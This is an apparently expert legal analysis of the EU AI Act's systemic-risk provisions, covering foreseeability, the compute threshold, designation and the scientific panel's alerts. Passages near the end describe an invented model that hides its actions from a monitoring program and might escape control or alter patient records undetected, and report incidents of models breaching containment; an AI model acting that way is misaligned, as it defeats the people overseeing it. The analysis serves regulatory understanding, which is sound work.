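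The main counterargument is that, in practice, a provider cannot block a route to harm that it does not know about. Article 55 also requires the provider to assess the sources of a risk, so a vague awareness that something might go wrong is not enough. But recital 110 lists fairly general factors behind systemic risk, such as a model's autonomy, its access to tools and how easily someone can remove its guardrails. The provider probably has to foresee the kind of harm and recognise which features of its model could contribute to it, but not predict the exact sequence of events.

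Whether a harm is reasonably foreseeable then depends largely on how broadly one describes the kind of harm. Nearly everything is foreseeable under a description as broad as "harm to public safety", but almost nothing is under one as narrow as "failure of this make of relay after these commands". The recital's categories, such as disruption of critical sectors, are the most natural choice because the legislators used them.

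### An invented case: the power grid

Suppose a provider releases a model in January. In September, criminals use it to disable a regional power grid, leaving three million people without electricity for four days. Three versions of this example test the "reasonably foreseeable" standard.

**A published route.** Before the release, researchers had published demonstrations that models of this ability could find and exploit flaws in the software that controls substations. The criminals used the model to do this. The harm was clearly foreseeable, because the recital names this kind of harm and researchers had already shown how it could be caused. The provider therefore had to assess and mitigate the risk. It did not necessarily break the law, however, because foreseeability only determines whether the duty covered the risk. The provider may have tested the model properly and installed good safeguards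 that a determined attacker still got round.

**An unknown route to a known kind of harm.** This time the model worked out how to switch hundreds of thousands of car chargers on and off together until the grid became unstable and shut down. Suppose nobody had described this method before. If the exact route had to be foreseeable, the provider would have had no duty to deal with the risk. That would be strange, because the ability to find unknown weaknesses is what makes such a model dangerous, and the provider's duties would shrink as that ability grew. The European Union's liability directive avoids a similar result. Under the directive, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes.

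The attack was therefore probably "reasonably foreseeable" under the definition. The unknown route affects which safeguards the Commission could have expected, though. The provider had no reason to block instructions about car chargers in particular, but it could have trained the model to refuse help with attacks on infrastructure, watched for suspicious accounts, or given only vetted users access to the strongest cyber capabilities.

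Suppose that the model caused a new kind of damage to society, X, which nobody had described, and that X made the grid fail. X has to stay abstract because a realistic example would describe the harm. The blackout is still a disruption of a critical sector, and the provider should have considered that its model might contribute to one. But X itself was not reasonably foreseeable, whether one looks at the kind of harm or the route to it.

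If the model had millions of users, X might still fall within the definition through the model's reach, because of the word "or". This would make little difference before the event, since nobody can estimate the probability or severity of a harm they can't describe. At most, the provider could be expected to keep looking for unfamiliar effects. After the event, X is an "actual" effect, and the provider may have to report it as a serious incident. Once the facts are known, other companies with comparable models can foresee it too.

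### Carey's objection

Carey argues that the Act uses systemic risk as a stand-in for uncertainty about what general-purpose AI models will do. In finance, the term refers to failures that spread through connected institutions, and the 2008 crisis gave regulators a well-documented case. The Act extends the term to a model's effects on democracy, equality and much else, which Carey considers speculative and diffuse. Legislators added the concept late, after ChatGPT appeared during their negotiations.

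In Carey's view, this makes uncertainty a permanent part of the law, because authorities depend on experts to identify risks and expert opinion changes. Carey's example is an EU rule on the mesh of fishing nets. The rule was meant to protect small fish, but experts later concluded that removing the large ones left a poorer genetic stock. The definition of high-impact capabilities is also unstable, because it always refers to the most advanced models so far.

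Providers supply much of the missing content by testing their own models, assessing their own risks and taking part in drafting the Code. Carey expects them to favour risks they can measure, and points out that the Code's third draft moved risks to fundamental rights from the compulsory list to an optional one. The four compulsory risks in the final Code do not include discrimination or fundamental rights either, so this concern still applies. Carey also notes that much of the harm would occur through products built on these models, yet the companies that make those products have few duties unless the product is high-risk.

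One reply is that safety law has always used open standards. The central rule of the European Union's product safety regulation, that companies may sell only safe products, is vaguer than anything in Article 3(65). Manufacturers analyse the risks themselves before selling a product. European standards spell out what the rule requires, and a product that meets them is presumed safe for the risks they cover. Where that presumption does not apply, authorities look to other standards, Commission guidelines, industry codes of good practice, the opinions of expert committees and what consumers can reasonably expect. Authorities can still act against a product that meets every standard if there is evidence that it is dangerous.

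Carey accepts that leaving such decisions to companies is "not that unusual" in risk regulation, but finds it more troubling when the risks are so severe and wide-ranging. Gstrein and colleagues are less worried about the Act's broad definition of general-purpose AI. They agree that it needs interpretation, but suggest that its flexibility may have persuaded the legislators.

Product safety rules for goods such as toasters also use open definitions and let manufacturers assess themselves, so the comparison with product safety answers the complaint that the AI Act does both. The comparison is less convincing when it comes to what companies can use to apply the definition. A toaster manufacturer can draw on decades of accident records and detailed technical standards, whereas providers of the most capable models have a short record of incidents and no harmonised standard. The public also has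 no settled expectations about matters such as protection from a loss of control over AI.

What counts as foreseeable grows with every published finding and incident, as X does in the power-grid case, so Carey's claim of permanence goes too far. But each new model may have abilities that no outsider has studied. When a model is released, which is when the duties matter most, the provider's own tests will often be the best evidence of what is foreseeable.

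## When does the law treat a model as posing systemic risk?

Providers learn what a new model can do mainly by testing it, which they cannot do until training is well under way. The Act therefore starts with an earlier signal, the computing power used for training, which providers can estimate in advance.

The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out two ways a general-purpose model can be classified as posing systemic risk. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes once training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The second is designation, in which the Commission decides that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, regardless of how much compute its training took. Article 52 lays down the procedure for designation.

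### Counting the operations

A floating-point operation is one calculation with decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. Training takes an enormous number of them because the computer repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output) as it processes the training data. Developers measure text data in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to estimate the total. They bind neither providers nor courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. For large language models of the "dense" kind, in which every parameter helps to process every token, they give this approximation:

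training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, more than three times the threshold. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on the same data takes 6.3 × 10^24, which is below it. With 15 trillion tokens, a model reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. But the 70-billion-parameter model would also cross it if its developer used 24 trillion tokens.

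Providers can instead estimate training compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Suppose a company trains on 10,000 chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, the figure the Commission uses for one common Nvidia chip, and achieves half of that. It would pass 10^25 operations on the 24th day.

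The Commission accepts compute estimates with an error margin of 30%, so a provider that reports between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 operations could be on either side of the threshold. The guidelines have no rule for which side to assume. The provider must record its assumptions and uncertainties, and if its estimate is below the threshold, it should keep monitoring its actual compute use.

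The threshold applies to cumulative compute, so it includes fine-tuning after the main training run and the compute used to generate private training data. A provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. It may leave out compute used for evaluations, failed experiments, generating synthetic data that anyone can obtain, and training the "parent" model in distillation, where a large model teaches a smaller one.

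Under these rules, a model can exceed the threshold before its own training begins. Generating a token takes roughly a third as many operations as training on one, so the 400-billion-parameter model would use about 1.2 × 10^25 operations to generate 15 trillion tokens of private data for a smaller model. Those operations would count toward the smaller model's total, but the much larger number used to train the 400-billion-parameter model would not.

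### What the law presumes

Article 51(2) presumes only that a model above the threshold has high-impact capabilities. Article 51(1) classifies a model with those capabilities as posing systemic risk, so the duties in Article 55 apply. The Commission does not have to show that the model has hurt anyone, that someone will probably misuse it, or how likely harm is.

The recitals go slightly further than the article. Under *Recital 112*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a model that meets the threshold "should be presumed to be" a model with systemic risk, so the presumption would cover risk as well as capability. The two versions usually lead to the same result, because the Act treats every model with high-impact capabilities as a model with systemic risk unless its provider successfully argues otherwise. But they differ in how confident they suggest the law is. The article's presumption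 is a factual guess about ability, which tests can later confirm or refute, while the recital's is also a guess about danger.

Neither version is a presumption of harm. A training run of 2 × 10^25 operations does not show how probable or severe a harm would be, whether the model's main danger is cyberattack or manipulation, or whether the model poses any danger that its provider's safeguards fail to contain. The presumption determines who must investigate these questions, which are left to the assessment under Article 55.

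### Notification

Under *Article 52*, a provider must notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks, once its model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". The quoted wording often moves the deadline to before training begins. A company has to reserve chips and plan its budget before the main training run, so the Commission expects it to estimate the compute then and to notify if the estimate exceeds the threshold.

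The provider must give the estimate in its notification to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25, and explain how it reached that figure. A provider that starts below the threshold may have to notify later. For example, if it releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations and then uses another 2 × 10^24 to improve it, the guidelines treat this as further development of the same model, and the total of 1.1 × 10^25 exceeds the threshold.

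If a provider fails to notify the Commission, it risks a fine, and the Commission can designate the model once it finds out. The duties then apply from the date the model met the condition, not the date of the decision, so failing to notify does not lawfully postpone them.

### Contesting the presumption

A provider can argue in its notification that its model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. Article 52 requires these arguments to be "sufficiently substantiated". The Commission must reject them if they are not and the provider has failed to demonstrate that the model does not present systemic risks.

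Under the guidelines, a provider can argue either that its model lacks high-impact capabilities despite the compute used to train it, or that the model has them but still presents no systemic risk.

For the argument about capabilities, the European Commission expects actual or forecast benchmark results, which are scores on standard tests. It strongly advises providers to add any other information relevant to the model's capabilities, such as its design, its training data and the tools it will use. It then asks whether the arguments manifestly call the presumption into question. The word "manifestly" does not appear in Article 52, but it echoes the Digital Markets Act, the EU's 2022 law on the largest online platforms, which has a similar presumption for companies above certain size thresholds.

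Suppose a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations scores far below the leading models on every major test, perhaps because its developer used poor data. Its provider has a good case against the presumption, and the Commission says it will also consider how far the compute exceeds the threshold, which in this example is not far. If the model instead matched the leading models in programming but trailed them in everything else, the mixed evidence would probably not manifestly call the presumption into question, so the presumption would stand. Scientific uncertainty about what the model can do therefore puts the provider at a disadvantage.

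This is harder because the provider submits its arguments with the notification, which may be due before training starts, when there is no model to test. The provider must then rely on scaling analyses, which extrapolate from smaller models. These analyses may predict average scores fairly well but miss a particular dangerous ability. A cautious Commission could reject one for that reason, and the provider could reply that nobody can offer better evidence at that stage.

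Providers have little scope to make the other argument, that a model with high-impact capabilities presents no systemic risk. The Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason. If a provider trains its model to refuse questions about weapons, the Commission still considers it a model with systemic risk and treats the safeguards as mitigation under Article 55. This makes sense, because otherwise a company could avoid the duty to check its safeguards by asserting that they work. Providers can therefore use the argument only for models that are advanced solely in areas where advanced ability endangers nobody, and few general-purpose models are likely to qualify.

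Before rejecting any argument, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and let it see the file. The final decision must give reasons. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and the provider's duties continue in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the provider is free of those duties from the day it learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission may then reverse its acceptance.

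### Designation and its seven criteria

The Commission can designate models that fall below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk. It can do so on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, which is a reasoned warning from the scientific panel. It has had this power since 2 August 2025. Under Recital 111, it should base its decision on an "overall assessment" of the criteria in Annex XIII, so a model does not have to meet all of them.

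A hypothetical model can illustrate what the criteria cover. A company distils it, with permission, from another company's model, which took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train. The distilled model takes 5 × 10^24 operations, including those used to generate its developer's private data. The left-hand column summarises Annex XIII, based on the copies from Mishcon de Reya and from Springflod, a Swedish consultancy.

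| Criterion in Annex XIII | The invented model |
|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | 42 billion |
| (b) Quality or size of the training data | 20 trillion tokens |
| (c) Training compute, or a substitute such as estimated cost, time or energy | 5 × 10^24 operations |
| (d) Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences | Text and computer code |
| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy, scalability, adaptability to new tasks and access to tools | Close to its parent on most tests; can run programs and browse the web |
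| (f) High impact on the internal market through reach, presumed from 10,000 registered business users in the Union | 12,000 registered business users |
| (g) Number of registered end-users | 3 million |

Criteria (a) to (e) concern what went into the model and what it can do, while (f) and (g) concern how widely people use it. None refers to deaths, financial losses or past incidents, so the Commission can designate a model that has harmed nobody. Involvement in an accident is not enough to put a model in the class, although a successful cyberattack might be good evidence of its abilities under (e).

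The presumption in (f) is narrower than the one about compute. It establishes only that the model has a high impact on the internal market through its reach, which is one of seven criteria. An unremarkable translation model with 50,000 business customers would easily meet that criterion, but the Commission would still have to make the overall assessment. Since Article 51 refers to "capabilities or an impact", the Commission could try to designate such a model for its reach alone. It would then have to explain what systemic risk a harmless translation model poses, which seems difficult.

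The wording is also somewhat unclear about whom to count. The presumption applies when a provider has made the model "available to" 10,000 registered business users. If a cloud company offers the model to 40,000 European customers and 600 use it, a literal reading counts all 40,000. Any model on a large platform would then reach the threshold easily, and the count would give the Commission a poor measure of how much businesses actually depend on the model.

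### Is the distilled model in the class?

The compute presumption does not apply to the hypothetical model, because 5 × 10^24 is half the threshold. If its parent model's training compute also counted, the total would be 4.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

The answer might change if one company had made both models. The guidelines treat whatever a provider develops from one large training run as a single model, and they mention distillation as a technique that blurs the boundaries. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a comment from the law firm DLA Piper, concludes that efficient variants of a larger model still count as general-purpose models if the larger one did. By the same logic, a company's own distilled model would inherit the larger model's systemic-risk status. But the guidelines do not resolve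 whether it does. Their annex excludes the larger model's training compute in every case of distillation, and a small model that starts with its own training run is hard to describe as a later stage of the large one.

The invented model may already be in the class even without the presumption. Article 51(1) covers any model that has high-impact capabilities, and crossing the threshold only creates a presumption that a model has them. If the distilled model matches the most advanced models in proper tests, its provider has the duties in Article 55 from that moment. Under the guidelines, however, a provider must notify the Commission only if its model crosses the threshold or if it makes a sufficiently large modification to a model that already has such capabilities. The distilled model's provider could therefore have the Article 55 duties without having to notify the Commission, and possibly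 without realising that it has them.

Designation removes that doubt. The Commission would have a strong case for it, since the model performs almost as well as its parent, can use tools and has more business users than the number in (f). In its answers on AI agents, the Commission says that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" for designation. The model's modest size and compute under (a) to (c) weigh against designation, but they are poor evidence about a distilled model, because developers use distillation to get more ability from less compute. The duties would apply from the day the provider learned of the designation decision.

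The strength of the case depends on the tests in (e). If the model does well only on questions that resemble its training data, a known weakness of distilled models, its scores may overstate what it can do. The provider should present evidence of this before the Commission decides, because it will be harder to use afterwards.

### Reassessment and court review

Starting six months after designation, the provider can ask the Commission to reassess the model. The request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must take the request into account but does not have to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider has to wait at least another six months before asking again.

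New reasons may arise without any change to the model, because the standard for high-impact capabilities changes with the leading models. If competing models overtake the hypothetical model within a year, its provider can argue that it no longer belongs in the class. That argument would be weaker if the model had gained users in the meantime, since reach is also a criterion.

The provider of a model that entered the class through the compute presumption can present arguments with its notification, but Article 52 gives the right to request reassessment only to providers of models designated under the Annex XIII criteria. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could fall far behind its competitors and remain above the threshold. The Commission could presumably still agree that the model had left the class, or raise the threshold for everyone, but the model's provider has no explicit right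 to ask for either.

A provider that considers a decision wrong from the start has to challenge it in court. Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, it can ask the General Court to annul the decision, normally within two months. That deadline has long passed by the time the provider can request reassessment, and an error in the original decision does not count as a new reason for reassessment. The decision continues to apply during the court case unless the court suspends it.

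The judges can check whether the Commission interpreted the Act correctly, gave adequate reasons and heard the provider. They will probably defer more on technical questions, such as whether test results show high-impact capabilities. There they would look for a manifest error, as in the antibiotic and insecticide cases. In 2024 the General Court dismissed a challenge by ByteDance, TikTok's owner, after the Commission had rejected its arguments against the similar presumption in the Digital Markets Act. That law concerns market power, so judges could apply the ruling to an AI case only by analogy.

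A provider might do better by challenging the guidelines themselves. Only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it might find that "manifestly" sets a higher standard than "sufficiently substantiated". The Commission also relies on its own reading of the Act when it excludes arguments about safeguards. Article 52 refers to a model's "specific characteristics", and a provider could argue that a safeguard built deep into the model is one of them.

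### Compute as a proxy

The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but defends it as practical because it combines model size and the amount of data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily. For the same reason, the Commission uses 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold, as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose.

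The guidelines' examples show why model size would be a worse measure than training compute. A language model with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 operations to train, while one with 3.8 billion took only 7.5 × 10^22, because the smaller model was trained on about eleven times as much text. Ranking the two by parameters would reverse their order by compute. But the examples do not show that ranking by compute matches the models' abilities, since the Commission published no test results for them.

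Critics argued in 2025 that gains in efficiency and in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, were already undermining the threshold. Compute used for reinforcement learning counts towards the total where it directly updates the model, though providers may leave out the compute used to train the separate models that score its answers. Because a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning can add a great deal of ability, two models with the same total may differ widely in what they can do.

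Efficiency gains cause a related difficulty. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 4 × 10^25 operations to train today would take 5 × 10^24 in three years, half the threshold. Under the Act, excluding the later model might be the right outcome, because three-year-old abilities would probably no longer match those of the most advanced models. But if the first model could help someone attack a hospital's network, so could the later one. A class defined by comparison with the most advanced models can therefore exclude models whose danger has stayed the same, or even grown because more people can afford to train them.

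The measure does not count any compute used after training, because Recital 111 includes only activities meant to improve the model before deployment. Many recent models work through a problem at length before they answer, and they often do better with more compute. A provider could therefore improve its model's performance by letting it work ten times as long on each problem, without adding to the counted total.

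The threshold can also catch too many models. As chips become cheaper, companies far behind the leaders will be able to afford 10^25 operations. In December 2024, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) still put the number of companies developing models in the class at a handful. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and lists algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency as reasons. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, so that it catches capable models trained with little compute, while cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it, so that it leaves out ordinary models. A single threshold cannot do both, which may be why another of the Commission's answers mentions additional thresholds as an option.

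Defenders of the threshold reply that it is only a first filter. Providers can contest the presumption when the filter wrongly catches their model, and the Commission can designate models that the filter wrongly misses. This answers much of the criticism, especially as nobody has proposed an equally simple measure that is available before training. Benchmarks measure ability more directly, but they require a trained model, and developers can train models specifically to score well on them.

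The two corrections are not equally reliable, however. A provider whose model is wrongly caught by the threshold knows about the error and has every reason to contest it. If the threshold misses a dangerous model, the provider has little to gain from reporting it, so the AI Office or the scientific panel must discover it. The threshold is therefore likely to leave out capable models more often than it keeps in weak ones. Recital 111 says thresholds should be "strong predictors" of capability and systemic risk, a standard that distillation in particular makes harder to maintain.

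### The threshold and its use in 2026

The Act's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) did not amend Article 51 or Article 52. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation by adopting a delegated act, which the European Parliament or the Council can block.

There is no firm public evidence that by December 2026 the Commission had designated any model or accepted any provider's arguments against the presumption. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 29 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes them as a preliminary step and mentions no designation.

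Outsiders may not learn quickly whether the Commission has accepted a provider's arguments. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, but it may protect trade secrets and confidential business information. Article 52 does not require it to publish its decisions on providers' arguments. If the Commission accepted the arguments for a model that outsiders expected to see on the list, they would notice only that the model was missing. They could not tell whether the provider had persuaded the Commission, had never notified it, or had used less compute than they assumed.

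## What must the scientific panel know before it raises an alert?

The Act relies partly on the scientific panel to find capable models that the compute threshold misses. The panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert about such a model, or about one already in the systemic-risk class.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68* lists the panel's tasks. Besides warning of systemic risks, the experts help to develop methods for evaluating models, advise on which models belong in the class, and support national authorities that ask for help. They cannot order a provider to do anything, and nothing in the article obliges the AI Office to follow their advice.

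### Who sits on the panel

The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of 60 experts to the panel on 1 June 2026. Sixty is the maximum under the panel's detailed rules, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). Members serve renewable two-year terms. Each country in the European Economic Area (the EU and three other countries) should have one to three members if it has suitable applicants. At least four-fifths of the panel must come from these countries.

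Zenner (2025), an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, objected to the quotas before the appointments in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply someone with the right knowledge. He wanted specialists in the most advanced models, especially people who had tested them outside the companies that make them.

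The resulting panel is a compromise. The European Commission's list of members includes someone from each of the 27 member states, but also 11 experts from outside the European Economic Area, among them the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Most members work in academia. Their expertise covers much of what Zenner asked for, including capability evaluation, cyber offence, providers' own security and the measurement of training compute. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as chair and Nicolas Moës of Belgium as vice-chair.

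During their term, panel members may not work for a provider of AI systems or models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The rule does not exclude former employees. Members must also declare any interests, including those of close relatives, that others could reasonably see as compromising them, and the Commission publishes these declarations. Article 68 forbids members to take instructions from anyone.

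Verdict reports that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, has become Lead Scientific Adviser, but does not specify which body he advises. It is most likely the AI Office, whose structure has included a post with that title since 2024. Abate is also listed as a panel member. If he holds both positions, he can help write warnings to an office he also advises, although he has only one of the panel's 60 votes.

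### How an alert comes about

Any member can start preparing an alert at any time, without a request from the AI Office. The Commission pays members only for tasks that the Office has requested, so work on an alert they start themselves is apparently unpaid. If at least three members want a hearing with companies, researchers or other interested parties, the chair may ask the panel's secretariat to organise one. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, run the secretariat.

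The panel can send an alert only if a majority of all its members, at least 31 of the 60, vote for it, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The European Commission justifies this requirement by pointing to the consequences an alert could have for the provider. Only a few of the 31 will be specialists in any one danger, so an alert about biological weapons also needs votes from members in other fields.

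*Article 90* (European Commission) requires the alert to be "duly reasoned". The alert must give a contact point for the provider, the relevant facts, the panel's reasons and any other information the panel considers relevant, including material it has gathered itself. The article does not require an estimate of probability, a minimum number of studies or a finding that the provider has broken the law.

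The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, for example by requesting information or evaluating the model. If it asks the panel for more information, the two weeks start only once the panel has supplied it. Before acting, the Office must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. Three panel members then advise the Commission on the measures. If the Office decides not to act, it closes the alert.

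According to the European Commission's *Recital 163*, alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers. The implementing regulation does not require the Office to explain why it has closed an alert, although the Office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's requests for data. In Pfizer, the court expected institutions that departed from their scientific committee's opinion to give reasons of a comparable scientific level. But that ruling concerned a ban and may not apply to a decision to do nothing.

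### Suspicion of something definite

Article 90 allows the scientific panel to raise an alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a model either "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions in Article 51 for classification as a systemic-risk model.

The panel can raise an alert about a model's classification without suspecting harm. Suppose a provider estimates its training compute at 8 × 10^24 operations, but the number of chips it used suggests three times as much. The panel could report the discrepancy, and the Commission could check it and designate the model. But this kind of alert achieves nothing if the provider has already notified the Commission and accepted that its model is in the class. For most of the leading models, the panel will therefore have to base any alert on a concrete identifiable risk.

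"Reason to suspect" is a low standard. The panel must be able to state its grounds, but it may issue an alert even if it thinks the suspicion is more likely wrong than right. The low standard suits an alert because an alert can at most start an inquiry. EU pesticides law likewise sets a lower threshold for opening a review than for restricting a substance.

The panel must suspect a concrete identifiable risk, which is more demanding than descriptions of its role elsewhere imply. Article 68 refers to "possible systemic risks", and the European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) told applicants that the panel would warn of "emerging risks", but possible and emerging risks can be vague.

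These requirements are compatible if the low standard applies to whether the risk exists and the demanding one applies to how the panel describes it. The panel would not have to show that the harm is likely, but it would have to identify the model, the ability or defect that worries it, the harm that could follow and roughly how, and why that harm would matter for the Union as a whole.

The first reading is better, although no court has ruled on the point. A stricter reading of "concrete" would make the panel wait until the harm was near or probable, which would give the word "suspect" little effect. It would also be odd if independent experts could not warn the AI Office about a risk that the provider must assess, since Article 55 covers "possible" risks.

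Even on that reading, the demand for detail means the panel needs more evidence in practice, because someone who can describe how a model might cause a particular harm has usually seen it do something similar in a test.

### Two invented alerts

Suppose two independent teams test the version of a model that any customer can buy. Each team has it try 200 times to take over a simulated electricity company network. The model succeeds 46 times for one team (23%) and 39 times for the other (19.5%), while its predecessor succeeded only twice. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of 3.5 percentage points in samples of this size, so the second test supports the first. Electricity companies in nine member states use the same control software as the simulated network.

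An alert based on these tests would meet the standard. The panel can name the ability, the likely target and the countries affected. It does not know whether the model would succeed against a real network, where engineers watch for intruders, or how many criminals would try, so nobody can calculate the probability of a blackout from the results. The panel does not need that probability to suspect a risk. The provider could argue that the simulation was too easy, but pointing to its safeguards would not be enough, because the testers used the public version with them switched on.

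The other alert concerns a model that its developer released last week to a few selected customers. No outsider has tested it. The developer's last three models, which came out six months apart, hid their actions from a monitoring program in 5%, 10% and 20% of attempts. Some panel members assume that the figure will double again, to 40%, and want to warn that the new model could escape human control.

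Three results are weak evidence of a trend. A straight line fitted to them gives only about 27% for the new model, and the doubling must end soon anyway because no score can exceed 100%. Both forecasts still put the new model's score above its predecessor's, which is probably enough to suspect that it is better at hiding. But the alert does not identify a concrete risk. It omits what the model would do once it had evaded the monitor, through which systems, and who would be harmed, so the AI Office would hardly know what to investigate.

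Suppose that a customer has also given the model control of servers that hold patient records for hospitals in six countries. The panel could then suspect that the model might alter or delete those records without the monitor detecting it. An alert based on that suspicion would probably qualify, even though the evidence about the model's ability is as weak as before. Extrapolation can therefore support an alert if other facts connect it to a particular harm.

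Outsiders often do not know how customers use a model. The wording of Article 90 therefore makes it easier to raise alerts about models that anyone can test and dangers for which good tests exist. Panel members whose concern is too vague for an alert can still work on an ordinary opinion, because the implementing regulation lets them take up other tasks on their own initiative. But an opinion does not oblige the AI Office to decide anything within two weeks.

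### The panel's work so far

The Commission originally expected to rely on the panel's alerts in the year before its enforcement powers began, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*. But there was no panel for the first ten months of that year. Applications closed on 14 September 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), and the Commission took more than eight months to announce the members.

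On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. The Commission lists three subjects for the meeting: incidents in which developers lost control of their models, the "monitorability" of models (how well people can follow what a model is doing), and recursive self-improvement, where AI systems help build better ones.

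The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, apparently without issuing an alert. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Office asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment and whether the EU was affected. It also asked what they had changed in their risk assessments and their safety and security practices. The Commission's account does not mention whether the panel will see the replies.

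The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November. Members discussed the scope of their initial work in five areas:

- evaluations;
- cyber risk;
- harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks, which arise from the way people and institutions use a technology;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
- loss of control.

Apart from evaluations, these largely match the four risks that every signatory of the Code must assess, though "socio-technical risks" could cover much more than manipulation. Almost six months after its appointment, the panel was still deciding what to work on.

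Nothing published by the end of November 2026 indicates that the panel has issued a qualified alert. An alert about the loss-of-control incidents would have added little, because the AI Office was already looking into them. Outsiders cannot rule out an unpublished alert, however. The panel's secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where that would reveal confidential matters, but the European Commission does not name alerts among the documents the secretariat must publish. The Office has to inform the AI Board only before it acts on an alert, so it could close one without outsiders learning of it.

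### How the European Food Safety Authority differs

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), whose findings on bees led to the insecticide restrictions, is an EU agency that carries out formal risk assessments. Under its 2002 founding regulation, the Commission, the European Parliament or a member state can ask it a question, and it can also take one up itself. The panel is similar in this respect, since it receives tasks from the AI Office and can add its own.

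EFSA and the scientific panel get their data in different ways. A company that wants approval for a pesticide or a food additive must submit safety studies, which EFSA's experts assess. If the studies have gaps, the company may not get approval. Providers of general-purpose models need no approval, so they have no application to complete. Those that signed the Code send their reports to the AI Office, but the panel has no automatic right to read them.

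The Commission generally has to obtain EFSA's opinion by law before it authorises a new food additive, but consulting EFSA is optional when it reviews a pesticide already on the market. The AI Office never has to consult the panel before it requests information, evaluates a model or designates one. It also has other sources of advice. The Irish Times (2026) reported that the Commission had hired outside specialists, including METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, to help it spot signs that models were evading human oversight.

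An EFSA assessment estimates a risk as far as the data allow, whereas an alert gives the AI Office a reason to begin such an inquiry.

The scientific evaluation on which the AI Act rests is therefore mainly what providers carry out themselves under Article 55. In food law, independent scientists usually assess a company's data before the Commission decides whether to approve a product. For AI models, that step is optional. Under Article 92, the Commission can appoint independent experts, including panel members, to evaluate a model on its behalf (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

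### Should the panel be able to demand data?

The panel cannot require a provider to hand over information. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, it can ask the Commission to do so, but the Commission is not obliged to agree. The request comes from a rapporteur, the member leading the task, and needs the support of at least a third of the panel, or 20 members. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate.

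This procedure is poorly suited to alerts that members start themselves. Only a rapporteur appointed by the secretariat can request data, and these members may not have a rapporteur. Recital 163 describes data requests as a way to equip the panel for its alerts, so the secretariat should appoint a rapporteur when members ask, although the implementing regulation does not oblige it to.

There are good reasons to leave the power with the Commission. A provider's test results may explain how to carry out an attack or switch off a safeguard, and every additional reader makes a leak more likely. Most of the experts have other jobs and may lack secure equipment. A demand backed by fines should also come from an authority that the provider can take to court. Finally, the panel needs only a reason to suspect a risk, and public tests can provide one, as in the electricity network example.

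However, the panel is supposed to prompt the AI Office, yet the Office decides whether the panel gets its evidence. The Office must give reasons for a refusal and report regularly to the AI Board on the requests it receives, so an unjustified refusal would be embarrassing, but the Office could still make one. Britain's AI Security Institute has managed without legal powers over developers. Farrell, whose argument for a stronger panel is summarised in The EU AI Act Newsletter, notes that the institute published extensive cyber tests within six days after concerns arose about Anthropic's Mythos model. He adds that this approach depends on the developers' goodwill.

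Even when the Commission obtains the data, only the rapporteur and two contributors may see it. An alert needs 31 votes, so at least 28 of the members voting for it would be relying on evidence they had not read.

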